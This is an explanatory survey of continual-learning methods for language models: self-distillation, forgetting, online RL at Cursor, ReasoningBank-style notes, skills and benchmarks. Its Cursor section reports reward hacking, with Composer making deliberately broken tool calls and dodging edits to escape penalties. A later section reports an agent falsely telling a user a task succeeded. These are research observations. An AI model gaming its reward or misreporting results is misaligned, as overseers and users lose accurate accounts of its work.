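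Stored ideas might also replace weight updates within a single problem. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced its training with a written memory that the system updates with lessons from earlier attempts. On the problems they tested with Qwen3-8B, they found this an effective and cheaper alternative to training. Unlike an adapter, such a memory doesn't depend on one model's weights, so a laboratory could give it to a newer model. But it would be useful beyond the original search only if its lessons also applied to the next problem.

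## Self-distillation across a sequence of tasks

Each TTT-Discover run starts from a fresh copy of the model, so one run can't damage what another learned. If a developer instead keeps training a single model, each new round changes the same weights that hold the earlier gains and can erase those gains.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, and training on chemistry raises that to 80. The developer then trains it to call software tools, with no chemistry in the data, and its tool-use score rises from 40 to 75. On the same chemistry test, it now scores 62, so it has lost 18 of the 30 points it gained.

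The second round measured success only on tool calls, so training could make any change to the weights that improved those, even if it made the model worse at chemistry. McCloskey and Cohen described this loss of earlier learning in neural networks in 1989. Mixing old questions into the new training reduces the loss, but the number of old questions grows with every task, and outside developers seldom have the data that gave a model its original abilities.

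Forgetting also seems to depend on who wrote the training text. Ordinary fine-tuning uses *off-policy* data, meaning answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning uses *on-policy* data, meaning attempts by the model being trained. Suppose a model solves a problem in its own way 10% of the time and writes the textbook's solution 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise its success rate to 90% by making its own correct solutions more common, which moves the model about 1.8 nats from where it started. Fine-tuning it to write the textbook's solution 90% of the time moves it about 5.9 nats.

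*RL's Razor* (2025) compares dozens of models trained on the same prompts, some with fine-tuning and some with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less, and a model's distance from the original predicted how much it forgot. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and traced it to the on-policy data rather than to other features of the algorithm, such as a penalty on drift. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that distance from the original model did not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. In that model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

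### Learning from a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method for learning on-policy from such examples. Like TT-RSI, SDFT uses one model as both student and teacher.

The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives a demonstration and an instruction to respond in its own way. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position in the student's own answer.

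Suppose the student is partway through a tool call and gives the right function name a probability of 20%. The teacher, which has the demonstration in its context, gives it 85%. Training raises the student's probability and barely changes its predictions at the many positions where the two already agree. Later the model has to choose the right function without a demonstration.

Shenfeld and colleagues checked the teacher on a set of tool-use problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of them unaided and 100% with a demonstration. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the demonstration contains the correct call, but they also read fifty of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in every one. The teacher was only 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

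The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave stable training but a weaker final model, because the teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes fed back on themselves.

### Three tasks in a row

For the main test of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model in sequence on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. The chemistry demonstrations came from repeated sampling. GPT-4o wrote up to eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept one with the correct final answer.

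With SDFT, the model improved on each new task and kept its performance on the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each task fell once training moved to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues plot the results on a scale from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the best score either method reached), so the size of the changes in percentage points isn't visible. The sequence was also short, with only three tasks. Still, the experiment directly tests whether learning accumulates, which most of the experiments in earlier sections did not.

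They also trained the model on facts it could not have known, from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. Some test questions asked about the facts directly, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
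| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT performed nearly as well as a system that is always given the right article. The results on indirect questions are better evidence of learning, because a model could answer the direct ones by memorising the wording of the training answers.

SDFT also outperformed the original model on the chemistry, tool-use and medical tasks at every number of attempts up to 128. In many of the reinforcement-learning results described earlier, by contrast, the base model caught up with more attempts. The difference makes sense because demonstrations bring in information from outside the model, as the teacher's solutions did in Yue and colleagues' distillation test.

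Fine-tuning on short answers can particularly harm a model that reasons at length. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions before training. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning lowered its score to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT on the same data raised the score to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens.

SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. On the chemistry questions, it scored below fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion parameters and 7 points above it with 14 billion. SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when it has no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of training. They acknowledge that the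 model still loses some of its earlier abilities.

### Turning failed attempts into a lesson

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) replaced the outside demonstration with information from the model's own attempts. In their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks them. If one attempt succeeds, the teacher receives it as an example. If none does, the teacher receives feedback on the failure, such as an error message or a failed test. The teacher then re-evaluates the original attempt token by token.

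One of their examples asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is that the list should not include n. Each token gets an advantage of

log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the student gives the plus sign a probability of 90% and the teacher, conditioned on the feedback, gives it 10%, the advantage is log(1/9), or about −2.2. Where the two agree, the advantage is close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same advantage, including the correct ones. If all the attempts in a group failed, GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero, while SDPO could still learn from the error messages.

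On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. Training used a random half of each problem's tests and scoring used all of them, so the scores measure improvement on problems the model had trained on. Hübotter and colleagues note that 48.8% is higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but the comparison means little because only Qwen3-8B had trained on these problems.

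The results on new questions are more modest. After five hours of training on each of four sciences and tool use, two models averaged about 70% with SDPO and about 67% with GRPO. SDPO did much better in chemistry and worse in biology. In these tests the program reported only success or failure, so the teacher's extra information was another of the model's own attempts. This selected attempt was used to show the model where its other attempts went wrong.

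### One hard question at a time

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on single questions to find any correct program. They chose 19 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 50% chance of solving in 64 attempts. On nine of these, the chance was below 3%. They left out problems that no method solved.

Best-of-k drew independent attempts from the unchanged model. A second method kept the weights fixed but showed the model the feedback on its earlier attempts, dropping the oldest when the context filled up. SDPO updated the weights after every 16 attempts. The table gives the chance of finding at least one solution within 2,750 attempts:

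| Method | Nine very hard problems | All 19 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Feedback in the context | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |

The two columns together imply that best-of-k and SDPO essentially always solved the ten easier problems within the budget. SDPO's final advantage comes from the nine very hard problems, where its 53.2% against 41.5% for best-of-k amounts to about one extra problem. One problem was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts.

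SDPO also needed only about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22% chance of success on the very hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward couldn't have sped up the search for a first solution.

The teacher could rarely solve these problems. At the start, its success rate was zero on 78% of them, even with feedback on an attempt. But it could apparently still identify bad steps well enough for many small corrections to add up.

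As with TTT-Discover, the experiment produced solutions worth keeping but didn't test whether the updated weights would help with another problem.

### When the gains don't last

On-policy training is supposed to protect old abilities, and Hübotter and colleagues' own check supports this, though only for one round of training on one subject. After training on the programming problems, the average score on general tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO, 41.8% with GRPO, and 41.4% with fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers.

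In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried SDPO on four subjects in a row: mathematics, science, tool use and coding. SDPO learned quickly at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached only 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, nearly back to where it started, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. A version whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step collapsed after the third subject and scored close to zero. GRPO gained less in mathematics and science at first, but it finished above the original model in every category.

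This conflicts less with the milder result from Hübotter and colleagues than it first appears to, because the severe losses came when several rounds of training followed one another. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on coding alone, SDPO with a frozen teacher did little damage to its performance on other tasks. Training on mathematics alone did more, lowering a logic-puzzle score from 81.6% to 74.5%.

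Their explanation is that the teacher determines what the model gets corrected towards, even when on-policy data determines where the corrections happen. GRPO makes the model's successful attempts more common without favouring one kind of success. An SDPO teacher with a particular solution in its context may give higher probability to that solution's method or formatting, even where another would work equally well. The student then changes more than it needs to, as in the textbook example. SDPO also changed the weights more than GRPO did, which fits this explanation.

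A moving teacher adds a feedback loop. The student copies the teacher's quirks, the teacher's weights move towards the student's, and the next update reinforces the quirks. In the mathematics experiment, moving the teacher 5% of the way to the student at every step gave 34.4%. Moving it 40% of the way every ten steps, about the same total movement, gave 55.0%. This test covered only one subject, so it doesn't show that steadier teachers would have prevented the four-subject run from failing.

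The teacher's extra knowledge can also hurt performance. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found drops of up to 40% in mathematical performance, which they traced to the model expressing less uncertainty as it reasoned. A teacher that has seen the answer doesn't need to write "wait" and try another approach, but a student facing an unfamiliar problem may need to do so. Hübotter and colleagues, however, counted shorter answers as a benefit. In their example, GRPO produced 5,549 tokens with 25 uses of "Wait" and a wrong answer, while SDPO produced 764 tokens and the right one. Both findings could hold if much of the hesitation is useless on familiar problems but some of it is essential on new ones.

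*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) helps show, in theory, when self-distillation should be safe. It models reasoning as a path through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few decisive. If the teacher gets hints only about the decisive steps, training changes the student's choices only at those points. Fine-tuning on complete solutions changes the student's choices along the whole path, including routine steps that other tasks also use. The proof assumes that the original model already handles the routine steps well, and that related tasks never call for different decisive steps at the same point. Real sequences such as mathematics followed by tool use may well break the second assumption.

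### Forgetting in models that people actually use

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that train on one narrow subject at a time. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) instead compared published models before and after a stage of training, testing nearly thirty such pairs on about a hundred sets of questions.

They counted individual questions instead of comparing averages. In the chemistry example, the fall from 80 to 62 could mean that the model lost 18 questions, or that it lost 25 and gained 7. Only the count of questions that went from right to wrong reveals the difference. Harmon and colleagues also subtracted an estimate of how many such changes would come from lucky guesses. For a multiple-choice test with k options, the estimate is

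(share wrong before) / (k − 1) × (share wrong after)

With four options, this is 0.20/3 × 0.38, or about 2.5 of the 100 questions. Roughly 22 of 25 apparent losses would then count as real.

In this study, models forgot far less than is usually reported in continual-learning experiments. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate losses, as did most reasoning training that started from a base model. A moderate loss still means 10% to 20% of the questions, which is a lot for someone who relied on the answers. Larger models tended to forget less. Losses were highest on questions about culture and general knowledge.

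The difference is probably due to the breadth of the training data. A large developer usually trains on many subjects together, so the chemistry questions keep reappearing. The exceptions fit this explanation, since models trained on a narrow set of coding problems forgot much more. Selection may also explain some of the difference, because a developer is unlikely to publish a model that has visibly collapsed.

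Two findings qualify the earlier experiments. First, Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so on-policy data may matter less when the training mixture is broad. Second, some of the losses were changes in how the model answered. Some coding models wrapped the answer to a general question in a program or gave a number where the test required a letter. The models may still have had the knowledge, but a user who needed a plain answer would not have got one.

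Averaging a model's old and new weights takes little compute and may recover lost abilities, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues averaged the two sets of weights equally after mathematics training. In one version they also kept only the largest patterns of change in each weight matrix, which raised the logic score from 74.5% to 79.4% but lowered the mathematics score by 6 points. Harmon and colleagues tried averaging on three other models and found no reliable benefit.

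### Learning from users at Cursor

Cursor, which made a code editor with built-in AI, updated the weights of models while customers were using them. Its Tab model predicted the programmer's next edit and suggested it, and the programmer could accept or ignore the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that handled over 400 million requests a day. Deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

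The reward had to teach the model when to stay silent. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making suggestions that users will accept at least a quarter of the time. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly in leaving out unwanted ones.

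Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which carried out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turned billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updated all the weights, and tested the new version before release. Frequent releases kept the data close to on-policy, because users were responding to nearly the same model that was being trained.

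In a comparison with randomly assigned users, the trained Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The company gives no margins of error. The effects on quality are small, but they measure usefulness more directly than a benchmark does, and the model needs no extra attempts to achieve them. Users act as the selector here, each judging one attempt.

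Selection based on users' responses can miss bad behaviour. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples weren't penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose this kind of cheating sooner than a simulation would. That seems right for behaviour that annoys people straight away, but less so for a subtle bug that the user accepts.

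### Testing a system that keeps changing

Cursor could test every version because all its users shared one model and new versions came only a few times a day. Even with these tests, small losses can accumulate. If each version is 0.1 points worse than the last at some task, comparing consecutive versions will probably not reveal it. At one update every five hours, the loss after a month would be about 14 points. Also comparing each new version with a fixed old one would reveal this loss.

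Testing gets much harder if each user's copy of a model learns separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a test at release covers only the model's starting point. Two copies that were identical at first can behave differently a month later because they have had different users. Retesting every copy after every update is not practical for a general-purpose system, and monitors tuned to the original model may miss new kinds of failure.

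Besides forgetting, they worry that safeguards can wear away and that training one trait can alter another. In one harmless case they cite, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to mention goblins. In others, training on narrow bad behaviour made models misbehave more widely. An attacker could also steer a system with a long series of requests that each look innocent.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating *trajectories*, the paths a system's behaviour can take as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories with both ordinary and hostile users. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies. They would then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change.

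The proposal is untested, and it could fail in two ways. Tiny differences in experience might grow until forecasting becomes impossible, as they do with the weather. Or a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulated histories never reach. A few bad histories can demonstrate either problem, but no number of good ones can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to favour systems that are easier to predict. Such a system might pause learning after a set amount of experience until someone checks it, or return to an earlier version when the monitor can no longer predict its behaviour.

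## Written lessons from parallel attempts in ReasoningBank

Weight updates are hard to check partly because nobody can read what an update has put into the weights. A written note is easier to check because a person can read it and delete a bad line. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that stores what it learns as short notes while its model stays frozen. It can also write notes from several parallel attempts at one task, so the extra attempts may help with later tasks too.

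### From a run to a note

The agent works through a stream of tasks, such as finding information on a shopping site or fixing a bug, and never sees the correct answers. Each task takes five steps:

1. The system finds the earlier task whose wording is closest in meaning and adds its notes to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the new task, saying at each step whether it will use each note.
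3. The same model reads the task, the actions and the final result, and labels the run a success or a failure.
4. The model writes up to three notes. After a success they explain what worked, and after a failure they explain what went wrong and how to prevent it.
5. The system adds the notes to its store. It never edits or deletes old ones.

Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model must write advice that applies beyond one website or question. *ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026), a later account by two of the developers, contrasts a simple rule, to click "Load More", with a lesson from a failed run. The lesson is to check which page is open before loading more results, to avoid scrolling forever.

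Google's Gemini-2.5-flash did better on 187 shopping tasks when it had notes from failed runs as well as successful ones. It succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with notes from successful runs only, and 49.7% with notes from both.

### Comparing runs at the same task

*Memory-aware test-time scaling* (MaTTS) gives the system more runs to learn from. In the parallel version, the agent attempts the same task k times using its stored notes. The model then reads all k runs together and writes up to five notes about what the good runs did that the bad ones didn't.

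A single run gives weak evidence about why it succeeded. If an agent sorts a list and then finds the right answer, the sorting may have been irrelevant. If three runs sort the list and succeed, while two skip the sorting and fail, the sorting probably mattered. MaTTS turns this comparison into text, whereas GRPO, which also compares attempts within a group, uses it to update the model's weights.

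There is also a sequential version, in which the agent rechecks a single run several times and its corrections go into the notes.

In one shopping task, the agent had to find the date of the user's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With notes from earlier tasks in memory, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

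Suppose five parallel runs attempt this task, and three stop at the recent orders while two read the history to the end. Any one answer could look right by itself, but when the model compares all five, it can trace their disagreement to how much of the list each run read. A good note would be to check whether a page shows all the records before answering a question about the first, the last or the total. That would also help someone looking for their oldest product review. A note to take the date at the bottom of the orders table would fail whenever the history continues on a second page.

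In one published example, the agent searched a shopping site with a vague query and got a long list of irrelevant products. The notes from this failed run included advice to write more precise queries and use the site's filters, which helped the agent avoid the same mistake later.

### Better selection or better notes?

Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that covers several kinds of website. They left out its map tasks because of problems with the map site. The table gives the success rate of one run per task. In the last column, that run is a random pick from the five:

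| Model | No memory | Notes from single runs | Notes from five compared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, notes from single runs also raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini-2.5-flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini-2.5-pro.

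Because the runs in the last column are random picks, choosing the best answer can't explain the improvement. On the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues also report what happens when Gemini-2.5-flash picks the best of its own five runs:

| Memory | One run | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 42.2% |
| Notes from single runs | 49.7% | – |
| Notes from five compared runs | 53.0% | 55.1% |

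The full system scores 16.1 points above a single run without memory. Of these, 10.7 came with notes from single runs, 3.3 with notes from comparing five runs, and 2.1 from selecting among the runs at the current task. The model selected poorly. At least one of the five runs succeeded on 62.1% of tasks, so perfect selection would have added 9.1 points instead of 2.1.

The model compares the runs only after they have finished, so the comparison can't have helped with that task. The 3.3-point gain therefore comes either from notes on earlier tasks or from luck. It amounts to only about six tasks out of 187, but the effect is probably real because notes from compared runs also did better for all three models on all five groups of websites. The gain doesn't come only from having more runs to write about, since best-of-five reached 55.1% when the system compared the five runs and 52.4% when it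 wrote notes from each run separately.

The design therefore separates the effect of selection from that of the stored lessons, but it doesn't show how much the lessons would help later. Lessons were added throughout the test, so the average mixes early tasks, when almost none were stored, with later ones. The agent also made five attempts at every task throughout the test. A test of lasting learning would freeze the stored lessons and give the agent one attempt at each new task.

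### The same notes, frozen

Zhu, Qi and colleagues ran such a test in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They built notes from half the tasks in each domain, froze the notes, and tested a single agent once on each task in the other half. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

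The agent, built on MiniMax-M2.1, was tested on new tasks in the same domain as the tasks that supplied the notes. It succeeded on 76.4% of them without memory, 77.9% with ReasoningBank's notes from single runs, and 81.1% with notes from four parallel runs. Comparing runs thus accounted for 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained. On the tasks that had supplied the notes, the total gain was 5.9 points, so about four fifths of it carried over to new tasks.

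This is good evidence of lasting learning. The notes changed while the weights did not, and the gain appeared in a new session, on new tasks, with one attempt. The evidence doesn't show whether notes about airline bookings help with other kinds of tasks, or whether the gain keeps growing over months of use.

Zhu and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with their own method, EDV. In EDV, two different models each attempt a task twice, a third model writes lessons from all four runs, and the system keeps only the lessons that both of the first two models approve. EDV reached 85.1%, 4 points above ReasoningBank's 81.1%. Some of that lead may come from the other models' knowledge, since ReasoningBank's notes came from MiniMax-M2.1 alone.

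Repeating a task can help show whether an agent learned a lesson or just got lucky on a retry. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tracks mistakes that an agent has corrected once. With a stored lesson, 76.9% of the corrections still worked at the next encounter and 67.3% at the one after. When the agent retried without storing anything, 52.4% still worked at the next encounter and 42.9% at the one after.

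### Playbooks and skills

ReasoningBank retrieves a few notes for each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which instead maintains a long playbook that goes into the model's prompt. ACE has three roles, all filled by the same model in the main experiments. The Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The Reflector works out lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns them into short new entries. Ordinary software then merges the entries into the playbook, updates counts of how often each one helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates.

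Small additions to memory protect against what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call context collapse. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, a single rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no memory.

ACE built a playbook from AppWorld's training tasks using only feedback such as whether the code ran. The playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's completion rate on the normal test tasks from 63.7% to 75.0%. Like the test by Zhu and colleagues, this test measures a single attempt at new tasks. But ACE learns from one attempt at a time, so it has no parallel runs to compare. It also needs usable feedback. On a financial labelling task, a playbook that the model updated as it worked raised accuracy from 70.7%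 to 76.7% when the correct answers were available, but lowered it to 67.3% when they were not.

A *skill* is usually a larger package, such as a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of work. *Trace2Skill* (2026) builds skills from many past runs. Several copies of a language model read separate batches of runs and propose edits, and a final step merges the edits into one skill folder. The copies work in parallel to study past runs, which need not be attempts at the same task. Skills built from one model's runs also helped models of other sizes and families.

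The skills a model writes aren't always useful. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares three commercial agents with and without skills on 87 tasks. Human-curated skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. When the agents wrote their own skills before solving the tasks, their success rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

Testing and revising the skills can reverse that result. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-6 Luna scored 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote itself, 56.4% with human-curated skills, and 60.7% with automatically optimised ones. The optimised skills scored higher than the curated ones in mathematics (92% against 40%) but lower in finance (26.7% against 37.8%).

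### When a mistake becomes a lesson

ReasoningBank's judge labelled only 72.7% of the shopping runs correctly. Ouyang and colleagues found that the agent's success rate changed little across simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. Advice from a mislabelled run may still be useful, but it can preserve the run's mistake.

Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. In a sample of shop tasks where at least one run had failed, human reviewers found that 16% of the notes ReasoningBank wrote from single runs similarly endorsed a mistake, compared with 11% of those written from four parallel runs. Comparing runs exposes a mistake that only some of them make, but if all four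 try the travel certificate, there may be no better run to learn from.

They also picked new tasks for which the system retrieved one of these bad notes. The agent succeeded in 40% of 60 runs with the note, 55% after they removed it, and 65% after they corrected it. Removing the note added only nine successful runs, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

Deleting a bad note also may not remove its error, because the system may have already written the error into new notes based on later runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which the error only affects the later runs.

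### Advice that is too broad

A true statement about one task can mislead the agent on the next. *Hippo* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a site for sharing code. The agent had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to, and there were none. The resulting note advised answering "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three similar tasks that did have matching repositories, the agent retrieved the note, answered "N/A", and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version of the system wrote a note on how to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts. With that note, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each task.

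*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports the same pattern more generally. Lessons often helped on tasks very similar to the original but hurt performance on related but less similar ones, and broad lessons without clear conditions did the most harm. ReasoningBank's instruction to leave out specific websites and queries helps its notes transfer to other tasks, but it may also remove the details that show when a note applies.

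Rewriting notes repeatedly makes this worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 update its notes from correct solutions after each of a series of ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve finding the rule behind a change in a coloured grid. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory in at least one of ten runs, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. The model had merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which they held.

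In a related experiment, they changed only how the model could update its memory:

| What the system stored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Notes that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| New notes only, written with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| New notes only, written without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Full records of past attempts, without notes | 76.6% |

This supports ReasoningBank's choice to add notes without editing old ones, but it also raises the question of whether to write notes at all. On WebArena, Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 42.1% with full records of past runs and 48.8% with notes. This may be because full records of web browsing are long and noisy, while a solved puzzle is short. A system can also keep both. ReasoningBank stores the original run alongside its notes, so someone could check a note against it or write a better one.

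### Notes that don't match the task

A good lesson helps only if the system finds it. ReasoningBank searches by the wording of the task, so a lesson about reading a whole list, stored under a question about purchases, may not turn up for a question about someone's oldest forum post.

Retrieving more notes reduces that risk but brings in irrelevant advice. With Gemini-2.5-flash on the shopping tasks, the success rate was 49.7% when the system retrieved notes from one earlier task, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Larger units, such as skills, have the same problem. *SkillLens* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents became unreliable when they had to choose from large, noisy collections of skills or received a skill that only partly fitted the task.

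### Notes that go out of date

A correct note can become wrong when a website or tool changes. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on small calendar, task-list and mail services that changed without warning. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field was renamed "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so an agent that repeated its earlier request created an event with no participants and told the user that everything had worked.

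Outdated experience did the most harm when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it listed priorities from 1 to 4 without specifying which end was highest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time.

Those agents still had the earlier task in their conversation. In separate tests with complete documentation, outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it was in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when it was in a memory file, a retrieved note or a skill. Agents with written notes checked the documentation more often, but most of their memory files still contained the old field or value.

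Telling the agents about the update hardly helped. A reminder to read the documentation, placed right next to the request, raised success to 99% when the documentation was complete but only to 25% when it was incomplete. The most reliable remedy was to have the agent check what the service had stored after each change and fix any errors. With incomplete documentation, this raised success from 23% to 69%, but it took 10.6 model calls per task instead of about three.

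## Continual Learning Bench and the test of stored experience

Continual Learning Bench measures how much stored experience helps by comparing a system that keeps its history with the same system starting afresh on each problem. Asawa and colleagues built it from six tasks. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems that share a hidden pattern, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent.

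### Measuring the gain

Because the tasks use different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the difference between the two runs by the room left for improvement:

gain = (average with history − average without) / (highest possible average − average without)

On the database task, the maximum total is 40 points. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 with its history and 8.20 without it. The history therefore added 13.85 points, or 43.6% of the 31.80 points still available.

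Total scores can hide differences in how much models learn. Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 15.0 on this task when they kept the full history in their context windows. Flash was weaker without its history, scoring 3.5 to Sonnet's 6.5, so it had learned more, gaining 31.5% compared with Sonnet's 25.3%.

The gain doesn't distinguish between a system that improves from 90% to 95% and one that improves from 20% to 60%, because both get 50%. It is also noisier than the reported margins of error suggest. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs with history for nearly every system but made only one without it. For each task, they give the gain the same margin of error as the score, which leaves out random variation in that single run. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4 without history scored between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19 in five different set-ups, a spread larger than most of the gains on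 that task.

### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The database task has 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. The data cover office products, electronics and musical instruments in ten tables, and the agent gets no description of the tables. Column names are short and cryptic. For example, `prc` is the price and `vrf` marks a verified purchase. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two categories are in dollars. One column holds an outdated average rating, meant to mislead an agent that doesn't look closely.

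For each question, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

1 − (queries used) / 15

To answer Question 8, an agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that starts from scratch needs two or three and scores 0.87 or 0.80 if it answers correctly.

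Claude Code averaged 0.55 per question with its history and 0.21 without it. Saving a query or two can't explain the gain of 43.6%. Much of the benefit probably came from avoiding wrong answers, since Asawa and colleagues found that scores without history often dropped to zero on this task. Even a perfect learner would have trouble reaching 40 points, which requires answering every question without looking at the data. With one query per question, the total would be 37.3.

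After question 20, a migration changes the database. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear. One table gets a "legacy" suffix and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it.

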